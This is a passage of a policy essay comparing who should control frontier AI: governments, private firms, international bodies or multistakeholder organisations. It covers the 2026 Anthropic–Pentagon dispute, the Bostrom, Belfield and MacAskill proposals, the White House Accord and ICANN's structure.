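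Ackerman does not ask this question in his proposal. He objects to AI companies "embedding" themselves in the security state and wants "the people" to take control. But the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, who commands that security state. Unless Congress wrote different terms, nationalisation would put the companies under people Ackerman distrusts.

Regional governments also complicate this category. The June order left in place the rules that Colorado, California, New York, Texas and Virginia were developing, and the White House has asked Congress to override state laws that it considers burdensome. A Californian who wants binding rules may therefore look to the state government for protection from AI companies and see the federal government as the obstacle, while a company that asks for "national rules" may mainly want to avoid California's rules.

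## Private firms as the holder

Firms already own and run nearly every frontier system, so anyone who would leave them in charge is defending something close to the present arrangement. Its defenders give different reasons:

- The market view: competition and ordinary law will steer AI better than officials could.
- The stewardship view: some firms have a public mission and know their systems better than anyone else, which makes them the best guardians available.
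- The counterweight view: firms may not deserve much trust, but a government already has the army and the police, and it shouldn't have frontier AI as well.

In 2026, a company refused to sell its AI to the military on moral grounds. A believer in markets expects a competitor to take the contract in such a case and sees no great problem. A believer in stewardship hopes that the company's judgement was sound. Someone who values firms as a counterweight to the government cares most that somebody outside the government was able to refuse.

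### Markets and ordinary law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the case for markets in June 2026. He rejects both outright nationalisation and its softer forms, and objects to licensing. He would rely on broad taxes and on rules that apply to business generally.

He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that firms in a market find out by trying them and risking failure. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. A government with a stake in a few of them would have to decide which firms and uses deserved support, and he thinks the United States would lose the dynamism that put it ahead of its rivals.

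His best evidence concerns regulators who end up serving the companies they regulate. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later appointed him to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the board could not be reformed and worked with Congress to dismantle it.

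Thierer also fears that a government stake in an AI company would threaten free speech. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with a similar stake in an AI company could press it to change its models' answers about politics.

The evidence from aviation is a serious warning to anyone designing a licensing office. But trial and error in a market works only when people can survive the errors. An airline that picks a bad route loses money and tries another, whereas if a model helped somebody release a dangerous pathogen, no later product could undo the harm. Ordinary law mostly applies after the damage is done, and a firm cannot pay more compensation than its assets cover. Thierer says little about harms on that scale, so his argument is much stronger for everyday AI products than for the most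 dangerous capabilities.

### Mythos and the firm as steward

Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos Preview model is a good test of stewardship. According to UN Today, the company gave usage credits to the 40 or so technology firms and selected institutions that received access. It gave up revenue by withholding the model from everyone else. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to break into computer systems. That ability came with better reasoning, so an outside regulator might not have known to look for it.

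UN Today objects that a private company made this decision without a government mandate, international oversight or national accountability. Anthropic's defenders can reply that no US law required the company to hold the model back, or specified who should have access if it did. Since no authority had the legal power to decide, the practical alternative was to sell the model to everyone.

That reply excuses the company for making the decision, but it doesn't make the company accountable for it. The firms on the list could find and repair their own weaknesses first, while a hospital or a small country's finance ministry that was left off had nowhere to appeal. Restraint also wasn't entirely against Anthropic's interests, since a model that the government badly wants gives its owner some bargaining power. UN Today also suggested that open equivalents might be widely available in less than a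 year, in which case the company's caution would have given the world some extra time and little else.

Bostrom makes a more general argument for stewardship. If AI advances very fast, he writes, legislators won't be able to draft rules in time, and much will depend on the discretion of those in charge, as it does with field commanders in a war. He accepts that the outcome would then depend on the values and competence of particular individuals. A charter can help. A public benefit corporation, for example, has a legally defined mission that gives its directors more scope to sacrifice profit. But a charter doesn't guarantee good judgement, and the individuals may leave.

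### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about how far a firm's control extends when its customer is the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 their terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

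That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Department. Anthropic had until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential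 to it.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The government had never before publicly given an American company this label, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The laws behind the label are meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage.

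### Who may limit how an army uses AI?

The government's case rests on the chain of command. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, but they did not elect Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complaining that the Department depended on one provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

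Anthropic agreed that the Department makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It presented its limits as a manufacturer's judgement about what its product could safely do. The limits were in a contract that both sides could read, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Anthropic and the Department disagreed less than their language suggests. Both accepted that Anthropic could refuse to sell and that the Department could buy elsewhere. They disagreed over whether a firm that sells may prohibit some uses, and whether the government may punish it for insisting on those limits.

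OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon covers "all lawful purposes". Reason reports that the contract rules out autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department writes that policy and can change it, so a promise to stay within the law lets the customer set part of the limit. Congress could settle the matter with a statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that neither the company nor the Pentagon would set the limit alone.

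### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Department has installed it in a national security system, so the company had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. She accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

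On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". But the majority read the law as concerning what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would build in refusals of work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

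The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

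The opinions disagree less about the facts than their results suggest. A company may be unable to access a copy of its model on a military network and still decide how the next version behaves. Training a model therefore gives a company some control over its use, even without a contract term granting it. If the September ruling stands, that control becomes risky for any firm that sells to the military. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic warns that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

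The dispute gives the counterweight view some support, since a private firm refused to help with mass surveillance and a court protected it from part of the punishment. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the administration's AI plan, hoped the government would learn that it couldn't push such companies around. But the Pentagon still got its AI, because OpenAI was willing to sign. One firm's refusal restrains a government only if every other firm with a good enough model also refuses. Reason, which opposes state control of AI, doesn't trust any individual, company or agency to protect liberty indefinitely, and would rather build the limits into the technology.

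### Open global investment

Bostrom tries to make private ownership answerable to more people. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI and anyone in the world can buy their shares. His main example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", whose investors might include private savers, pension funds, charities and foreign governments. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. A rival that owned part of the project would expect a share of the profits and have some say in decisions, so it might have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it.

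Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has 1,000. All three earn profits. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the company might reserve the other classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and might give Class C shares to founders. Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes spread widely.

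Investors would need protection against expropriation, because an AGI company could make enormous profits with few employees, which would make it a tempting target. Governments could pledge in laws or treaties not to seize it. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through overseas subsidiaries and put data centres in several countries. Bostrom also describes a technical safeguard in which a group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key. The data centres would keep running only while enough of these countries sent regular signed messages. If the host country tried to take over the company, a set share of the group, such as two-thirds, could shut it down by withholding their messages.

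The host government would still regulate the company. It could block unsafe products, halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting staff. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom sees this as a kind of double veto, since both the company and the government would have real power. He thinks it could start sooner than an international project modelled on CERN or the satellite consortium Intelsat, because company law and property rights already exist.

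The events of 2026 make the promises harder to believe. The Pentagon blacklisted an American company over two contract terms, so it is hard to imagine the same officials letting foreign governments hold keys to data centres the military might depend on. The June export-control directive also showed that owning shares does not guarantee access, since a foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept the investment but lost access to the company's best models. Bostrom accepts that a host might restrict exports in this way, but argues that foreigners would still fare better than under a purely American state project.

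### Counting the owners

He supports that comparison with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve showing what share of the total each fraction of the world's population holds, counting from the smallest holder up.

Americans are about 4.2% of humanity. If they own a national project in equal shares and everybody else owns nothing, the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to the top. The area beneath it is a triangle of 0.042 ÷ 2, or 0.021, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.021, or 0.958. Nobody has precisely measured the coefficient for global stock ownership, but Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92, slightly above the 0.889 for global wealth, because stocks are more concentrated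 than wealth. On these numbers, open investment is slightly more equal than American nationalisation, even on the generous assumption that every American has the same influence over a state project.

The calculation is correct but sensitive to the choice of country. When a fraction p of humanity holds everything in equal shares, the coefficient is 1 − p. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so an Indian state project would score about 0.82 and easily beat open investment. A Chinese one would score about 0.83 if every Chinese citizen had an equal say in it. Few people would accept that as evidence that the Chinese state should hold AGI. The measure depends on the assumption that people within a country have equal influence, which is usually the point in dispute.

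It also measures shares rather than votes. Suppose founders hold 0.1% of a company's shares, all Class C, and everyone else holds Class A. For every million shares, the founders' 1,000 carry a million votes and the other 999,000 carry 999,000, so the founders win every vote that needs a simple majority. If the other shares were all Class B, the founders would need about 1% of the shares.

| Arrangement | What is counted | Gini coefficient |
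|---|---|---|
| American state project, equal shares | Ownership and influence | 0.96 |
| Global stock ownership, Bostrom's estimate | Ownership | 0.90–0.92 |
| Indian state project, equal shares | Ownership and influence | 0.82 |
| Global company, founders with 0.1% of shares in Class C | Votes | 0.95–0.96 |

The last row assumes that the other shareholders are as unequal as Bostrom estimates. In that case, founder shares remove nearly all of open investment's advantage over the American state project. The coefficients are similar even though a few founders who agree with one another can form a majority in the company, while a majority of equal votes among Americans takes about 170 million people.

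Bostrom offers his vote numbers only as an illustration, and a company with one vote per share would avoid the problem. But he notes that founders may want to keep control when they let in new investors, and that small groups hold controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. Widely held companies have a milder version of the problem. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control roughly a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives. The comparison is a little generous, because most people choose a fund for its returns and fees, not for how it votes.

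### The White House Accord

A less ambitious way to make firms answerable is to let them regulate themselves while others watch. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, takes this approach. It has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
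2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

"Supervised self-regulation" is a fair description of the Accord, though the supervision is light. The Accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the voluntary pledge "morally binding", and ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

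Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors too, but the law requires the audit, sets standards for the accounts and punishes executives who falsify them. The Accord includes audits but no such laws to back them. An auditor who found a dangerous fault could report it to the board committee, but none of the four layers would let the auditor delay a release. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). People who support the Accord as a first draft of a statute want the state to make the rules eventually, unlike those who think it sufficient and would leave that power with the firms.

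### Competition and commercial interest

The Accord may help with a problem that any cautious firm faces. A company that delays a model to test it loses ground to the others, and if it declines to build something harmful, a competitor may build it instead. When all the leading American firms make a promise together, each loses less by being cautious. But no Chinese developer signed, and a company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a strong reason to do the same.

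Firms also earn money by releasing models, so they have a commercial interest in judging them safe. Their defenders answer that a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Bostrom adds that shareholders have to live in the world that AGI changes, so they may care about more than profit. This is plausible for a company with a few large, long-term owners, but less so for one with millions of small investors, whose individual votes hardly matter. Even a careful company's shareholders would be exposed to whatever a careless competitor released.

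A single AGI company, one of the versions Bostrom considers, would have no domestic rivals to overtake it if it paused. He doesn't say whether he prefers it to several competing firms. To keep it the only one, the government would have to refuse licences to its competitors or force them to merge with it. The company would then owe its position to officials, a dependence that Thierer warns against.

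## International institutions as the holder

A company like the one Bostrom describes could have shareholders everywhere and still answer to the government of the country where it was based. People who favour an international institution think no single government should have final authority over frontier AI, but they disagree about what the institution should do. Some want it to write safety rules and check that everyone follows them while firms or states keep building AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Others want it to build and run the systems itself, as CERN does with particle accelerators and Intelsat once did with communications satellites. Still others want a treaty banning the development of the most advanced systems.

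These positions would give international institutions very different powers. An inspectorate could do its job without owning any chips. A joint laboratory would own and operate its own systems but might have no authority over anyone else's. A ban needs only rules and a way to enforce them.

### Four institutions from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that together cover most later proposals. Its eleven authors included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics. They argued that national rules alone can't protect a country, because somebody abroad can misuse a model that a foreign firm built under weaker rules. Governments may also regulate too little for fear of losing ground to competitors.

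| Institution | Precedents | What it would do | Powers that would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate science panel | Assess the evidence on benefits and risks | None |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | Making rules |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it | Deciding access; owning and operating if it builds its own |
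| AI Safety Project | CERN; the ITER fusion project | Research how to make systems reliable and harder to misuse | None over frontier systems |

Half of these institutions would leave control where it is. The Commission would only advise, and even that might be difficult because research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin in 2023. The climate panel's recent assessment, by comparison, involved 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. The Safety Project would need developers to give it access to their models, and they might refuse for fear of theft.

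The phrase "a CERN for AI" is a poor guide to what somebody wants. Ho and colleagues used CERN as the model for their Safety Project, a laboratory that would study safety, but other people use the phrase for a laboratory that would build AGI.

Oversight by the Governance Organization could range from states reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to inspectors visiting large data centres. Ho and colleagues borrow a way to make states cooperate from aviation. Countries close their airspace to flights from places that the aviation agency hasn't certified, and they could likewise refuse to import AI from uncertified countries. The organisation would issue the certificates, and its members would penalise countries that lacked them. Its weakness is that international standards take years to agree, while a frontier model can be obsolete within a year.

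The Collaborative exists to spread powerful AI, but the most powerful systems are useful for attacks as well as for medicine or farming. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access as a reward to states that accept safety rules, and perhaps excluding those likely to use the technology for war. They leave open whether the Collaborative can both spread AI and prevent its misuse, and they don't claim that their four bodies are the best arrangement.

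### An inspectorate backed by chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, connects four institutions so that each supports the next. He begins with national law, which moves no power to the international level. A company planning a very large training run would first have to assess its risks and protect the model against theft, then pass independent tests before release. When he wrote, the usual threshold for such a run was 10^26 operations.

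An International AI Agency would then align the national rules and monitor whether countries, firms and data centres followed them. Like the IAEA, it would both spread the technology's benefits and guard against its dangers. Rule-making would become partly international, but the agency might not be able to stop the violations it found.

Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. The agreement would barely affect ordinary trade, since Belfield estimates that these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Manufacturers might also build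 in a component that needs regular signed permission to keep running, so that smuggled chips would slow down or stop.

This would give a small group of states real power to stop frontier AI development. The companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at existing export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He admits that excluded countries could object, as they do to the NPT, that it divides the world into those who may have a technology and those who may not. He answers that the United States already denies China these chips, and his plan would at least give China a way to earn access again. That is an improvement only if China believes that the United States would accept a favourable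 report from the agency.

The plan is also slow. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on a standard form of inspection until the early 1970s. Belfield finds this encouraging because it shows that a weak agency can become a strong one. But for someone who expects AGI within a few years, the delay is a reason to prefer a different holder.

Belfield hoped that national AI safety institutes and a series of government summits would grow into the agency. This became less likely soon after he wrote. Chesterman recounts that by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and that year's summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its name. Many attendees thought it was closer to a trade show.

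### A project the allies build together

Belfield's fourth institution would build frontier AI itself. The United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would pay for shared data centres and train frontier models there. Their partnership would take over ownership, operation and decisions about access. Countries founded CERN to share costs in a similar way, because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one small European state.

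Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN fails because AI has military uses. Rival states can study particles together because the results have little military value. He therefore prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under American leadership. Allies joined in tiers, and those that contributed more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

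He ranks three ways of building advanced AI on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five qualities and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and they don't show how large the gaps are. If the allied project is very unlikely to happen, its other rankings hardly matter. Its ranking on peacefulness is also open to doubt. Belfield reasons that several governments together can reassure an adversary better than one can. But a project that pools the chips, money and talent of all America's allies and excludes China might frighten Beijing more than a purely American one.

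### How Intelsat shared out its votes

The other, less familiar precedent for a joint project is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar say they think it resembles AGI more closely than the usual comparisons do, because satellites were mainly a commercial technology with strategic importance, while CERN is scientific and the Manhattan Project was military.

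The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the first Intelsat agreements in 1964. Members put in capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. Votes broadly followed investment and use. Since nobody had yet used the satellites, the negotiators estimated each country's share from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because of distant places like Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5%.

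On most questions, the United States could have won alone. But fourteen important kinds of decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European votes were also necessary. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. On those decisions, a united Europe could delay the Americans for two months but couldn't block them for good if the other three countries sided with them. In practice, the members settled most matters unanimously.

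The terms were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Intelsat also took over management from COMSAT, the private American company that had run the system. The Americans had expected to lose influence, but they cared more about the early choices, above all the type of satellite. They got one that could serve poor countries as well as the busy routes between America and Europe.

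MacAskill and Hadshar draw two main lessons from Intelsat. First, a country with a commanding lead chose to share a technology it could have built alone, because it wanted other countries' goodwill in the Cold War. Second, weighted votes let that country keep most of the control while giving its allies some real influence. They argue only that Intelsat would be a good pattern for an international project to build AGI, not that such a project is a good idea.

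MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively supports such a project and drafts a treaty for it, though he calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

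The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters by itself. Major decisions, including which company builds the system, what values it learns and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Those eight would hold only 15% of the votes between them, so all nine founders together would have 67%, barely more than two-thirds. If one of the larger founders voted no, the proposal would probably need support from countries that joined later. Nothing could pass if the United States opposed it, since all the other countries together would have 48%.

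MacAskill would add physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the engineering allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the full set. Members would promise not to use more than 10^27 operations to train a model elsewhere without the project's permission.

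On paper, all five powers would move to the international level, with a private contractor doing the engineering, but in practice some would move further than others. Control over release and stopping would be shared to a meaningful degree. Day-to-day direction would remain largely American, so that part of the plan resembles a national project with foreign shareholders. The founding countries also have only about 9% of the world's people. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international say over AGI.

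### Speed, secrecy and incentives

Bostrom, whose open global investment model is a rival to these plans, doubts that an international body could move fast enough. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty and then set up an untested organisation. Even an agency modelled on the IAEA, which would not build AI itself, might take years or decades to set up.

MacAskill and Hadshar can reply that Intelsat took two years to set up, from an American law in August 1962 to the signing of the agreements in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. The negotiators saved time by keeping the group small, staying out of the UN and postponing the hardest questions to the permanent agreements. This shows that a powerful country can set up an international project quickly when it wants one, but it is weaker evidence that a reluctant country would. European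 governments also couldn't hold out for better terms in 1964, because they couldn't build a rival system. Today the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that stronger allies might bargain for longer.

Bostrom also worries about secrecy. A global project might employ people from nearly 200 countries, some of them with diplomatic protection, and any of them might steal the model before it was safe to release. CERN doesn't have this problem because stolen results in fundamental physics can't do much harm. The usual reply is to restrict membership. Five of MacAskill's nine founders belong to the Five Eyes alliance, whose members already share intelligence, and dividing the model's weights would make any single theft less useful. This is a reasonable answer for a small group of allies, but it doesn't help a project open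 to everyone, so supporters of international control may have to choose between keeping the model safe and letting most of the world take part.

It is also unclear why anyone with power would agree. The companies and countries that lead in AI would give up some of their advantage, and governments would have to raise enormous sums. A joint project would also still have rivals. Intelsat did not prevent the Soviet Union from launching a competing system, and Bostrom doubts that any project now feasible would be large enough to take a commanding lead. Closing rival projects would require a separate agreement.

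MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Countries that gave up frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its profits, even if they never joined. He also lists threats that allies could make, such as withholding chip-making equipment from the United States or selling it to China. He admits that much of this looks far-fetched now, but expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe that AGI is close and that whoever lacks it will be at the mercy of whoever has it.

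Bostrom grants that some governments might close their own projects in favor of a joint one but not in favor of an American company. He suspects that if relations became good enough for a joint project, the same governments might also accept the company. This seems hasty, because a government that distrusts Washington has more reason to rely on a treaty body in which it has a vote than on a firm subject to American law.

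MacAskill mainly worries about bureaucracy and about putting so much power in one project. He still thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member would insist on checks against the others.

### A treaty under which nobody builds

How the owners divide their votes matters little to people who think nobody could control a superintelligent system. Andrea Miotti, writing in Persuasion, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. He would have the United States ban it at home first and then seek an agreement with other countries. Each government would enforce the ban on its territory and let the others verify this. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

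The "no one" answer still entrusts states, acting together, with defining superintelligence, inspecting places where it might be under development, and stopping anyone who tries to build it. They would probably also control access to chips. Nobody would own or operate the banned systems, while ordinary AI could stay with the firms that run it now. Miotti refers to countries enforcing the ban rather than a new world agency, though an agency could do the inspecting.

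Some supporters of a ban would lift it under certain conditions. In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Under the statement, the ban would remain until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Someone would have to judge when both conditions were met, and would therefore have the power to end the ban, but the statement doesn't specify who that would be.

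Miotti points to nuclear weapons as a reason for hope, since people once doubted that states could limit them and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and nine countries have them today. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the strongest states as well. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer precedent because it forbids the weapons to everyone, but its record is less encouraging. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. When governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, as Belfield notes, the American drug industry lobbied against them to protect its trade secrets, and AI companies would have the same motive.

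Miotti can answer that the data centres used for advanced AI are, for now, hard to hide, unlike a laboratory growing bacteria.

A ban and MacAskill's joint project both require a limit that nobody may exceed without permission, a way of checking data centres, and penalties for countries that don't join. But MacAskill's treaty makes an exception for one builder. He wants that builder to have a long lead, so that it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments. Miotti thinks the exception would defeat the purpose, because he doesn't foresee a technical method that would let even a careful builder remain in control.

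### Where governments stand

Governments have so far agreed to very little of this. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. China's proposal covered cooperation and common rules, but not handing over its own frontier models. The two governments therefore disagreed more about who should write the rules than about who should own the systems.

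In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel resembles the Commission that Ho and colleagues described. The panel can inform governments, but neither it nor the dialogue can bind them.

Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, is pessimistic about anything stronger. When states discussed the matter at a UN summit in 2024, he found them unwilling to create an ambitious institution or to fund one. That year the UN estimated that only the seven wealthy countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none. He thinks major changes in world order come from crises, as the IAEA came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He allows that countries sometimes act sooner, as they did in the 1987 agreement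 to protect the ozone layer, but they broadly agreed about that problem in a way they don't about AI.

The United States and China took the most notable step of 2026 outside any institution. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the two countries announced regular talks on AI and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the talks to resume by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the dialogue's title doesn't mean that the countries are discussing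 a ban.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said there should be no illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either country inspect or stop the other's systems.

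## Multistakeholder bodies as the holder

Supporters of multistakeholder bodies want governments, companies, scientists and the public to share decisions about frontier AI. They doubt that officials know enough to decide alone, or that firms are disinterested enough to do so. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, by contrast, connects two governments, and companies, scientists and the public have no part in running it.

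"Multistakeholder" is a flattering word, and organisers sometimes apply it to any meeting with a varied guest list. Four questions help to check whether a body deserves it:

- Who has a seat?
- Who has a vote?
- Who pays?
- Can a government overrule the result?

### How ICANN decides

ICANN is a non-profit corporation founded in California in 1998. It maintains the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .fr, and hands out blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries.

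ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee drawn from different parts of the internet community picks eight. The groups responsible for addresses, national domains and generic domains choose two each, representatives of ordinary users choose one, and the chief executive takes the last seat. Governments sit on an advisory committee, which sends a representative to the board without a vote. But the board can reject the governments' consensus advice only if 60% of its directors, or ten of the 16, agree. Companies that run or sell domain names provide most of the budget through fees, so ICANN depends on an industry it oversees.

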